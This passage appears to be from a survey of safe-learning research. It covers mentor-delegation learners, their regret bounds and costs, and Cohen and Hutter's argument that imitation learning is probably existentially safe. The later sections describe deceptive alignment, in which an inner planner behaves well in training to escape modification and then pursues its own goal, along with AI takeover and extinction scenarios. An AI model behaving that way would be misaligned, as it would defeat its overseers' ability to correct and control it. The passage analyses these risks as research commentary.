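|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Optimal policy | N^(3/4) | N^(1/4) |
| *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | N^(−1/(2d+1)) | N^((4d+1)/(4d+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues | Mentor's total reward | N^((2d+1)/(2d+2)) | N^((2d+1)/(2d+2)) |

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. Otherwise, it delegates the choice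 to the advisor.

This learner can end up much better than its advisor, who might take the best action only 10% of the time. But with such an advisor, ten hypotheses and two actions, the bound on regret falls to 10% of the maximum only when the learner plans at least 280 billion steps ahead, ignoring an unspecified constant. The learner also counts an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it, so the guarantee needs an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake, not even once in a million decisions.

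*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* allows an imperfect mentor. Its measure of success is the probability of getting through all N steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the learner's. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one.

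A learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. Suppose situations fall into many separate regions, and knowing the safe action in one doesn't help the learner find it in another. The learner has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones. The learner then uses exponential weights to predict what the mentor would do, but asks the mentor for help when the situation is too different from all those in which it has seen the mentor take the predicted action. Exponential weights keep the number of mistakes small, and asking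 for help limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

With one dimension and a million steps, the formulas in the table give an extra catastrophe risk of about 1% and requests in 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, the extra risk is 52% and requests occur in 72% of steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would need a much more compact description of the situation.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from safety to reward. The paper compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows their own path. The regret therefore includes the reward the learner loses by reaching worse states, which external regret would miss. The learner doesn't need to observe rewards. Its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every definition of catastrophe that meets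 the assumptions, including one in which losing access to the mentor's good states is a catastrophe. A learner that avoids all such losses also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The formula requires about 100 million steps in one dimension, and 10⁴⁴ in ten, to bring the average regret per step down to 0.01. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the learner can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem.

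A learner can also become cautious because it has something to lose. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that a new scheme would add little and might bring a huge loss. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so that it can learn from the mentor.

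In the long run the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor or better, except on about N^(2/3) of N steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. This protects against new kinds of disaster but doesn't limit how often the agent repeats something that a mentor did once. The mentor also has to take control often at first. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the random handovers alone leave the mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 4% around step one trillion.

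A learner without a mentor may still be able to abstain from acting. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies a learner that can abstain, and that learns by trial and error only where it can be sure that a mistake won't be catastrophic. The imitator in *Learning When to Stop* receives demonstrations of an expert's states and actions in one environment, and recordings of only the expert's states in another. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, and stops in the new environment when any of a small set of other policies that also fit the demonstrations would act differently. With a million policies and a million recordings from each environment, its guarantee still allows a loss of up to 14% of the largest possible total before it stops. Stopping must also be safe, and it may not be for a car on a motorway.

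### Could an imitator cause human extinction?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

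They restate and answer six objections. Three concern a planner that might arise inside the imitator and pursue its own goal.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. If part of a predictor makes these decisions in order to predict accurately, it might find that seizing the world's resources would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected a computation, which ends when the prediction is ready. The simplest explanation of its experience includes no influence on the outside world, so it would have no reason to plan for such influence.

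In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it would contain something that can plan as people do, often lazily and far from optimally. But simulating a plan to send an email doesn't send the email. Something in the imitator would have to carry out the plan, and the objection includes no reason to expect that.

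In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment. A planner inside a neural network might imitate humans well during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursue its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern systems trained on rewards. They argue that an imitator's inner planner would have no reason to believe in a future after the current prediction. They also argue that training would tend to remove the planner, because its only useful contribution is to approve the output of the part that imitates humans, which a fixed "yes" would do equally well. They concede that this last argument depends on the network's design and is "not a knockdown argument".

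The other objections are that the imitator might draw the wrong conclusion about where its data came from:

- Paul Christiano considered the possibility that a predictor takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings in a simulated world produce its data. These beings could supply accurate data for a long time, then insert errors that help them take control. Cohen and Hutter answer that a hypothesis without the beings explains the same data more simply. Christiano himself thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will build.
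- David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". The reply is that no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world to be sure of success, so the data clearly contradict the simpler rule.
- In a story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, an AI system comes to believe that it is the superintelligence in a story about AI takeover and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can't write a plan that would work in the real world, so neither would a system that imitates them.

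The rare-event calculation weakens the claim that a dangerous imitator would be easy to recognise, because an imitator that departed from human behavior once in a million episodes would pass almost any test. Christiano's block-stacking example also shows that an imitator may fail in ways that have little to do with being human. But a random error is unlikely to lead to a takeover, which would require a long series of competent actions towards the same end. The main dispute is therefore whether training to imitate can produce a hidden planner. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to doubt that it can, but they don't prove it impossible for real neural networks.

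Cohen and Hutter's conclusion may seem to conflict with their 2024 paper with Bengio and Russell on KL divergence. In that paper, an imitator gives some probability to simple behavior that no human would show. An imitator acting alone would rarely behave this way, but training on rewards can find such behavior and make it common. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planners that maximize reward a serious extinction risk, and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. Developers usually train language models first on human text and then on rewards, so the argument about imitators applies to the base model but not necessarily to the system people use.
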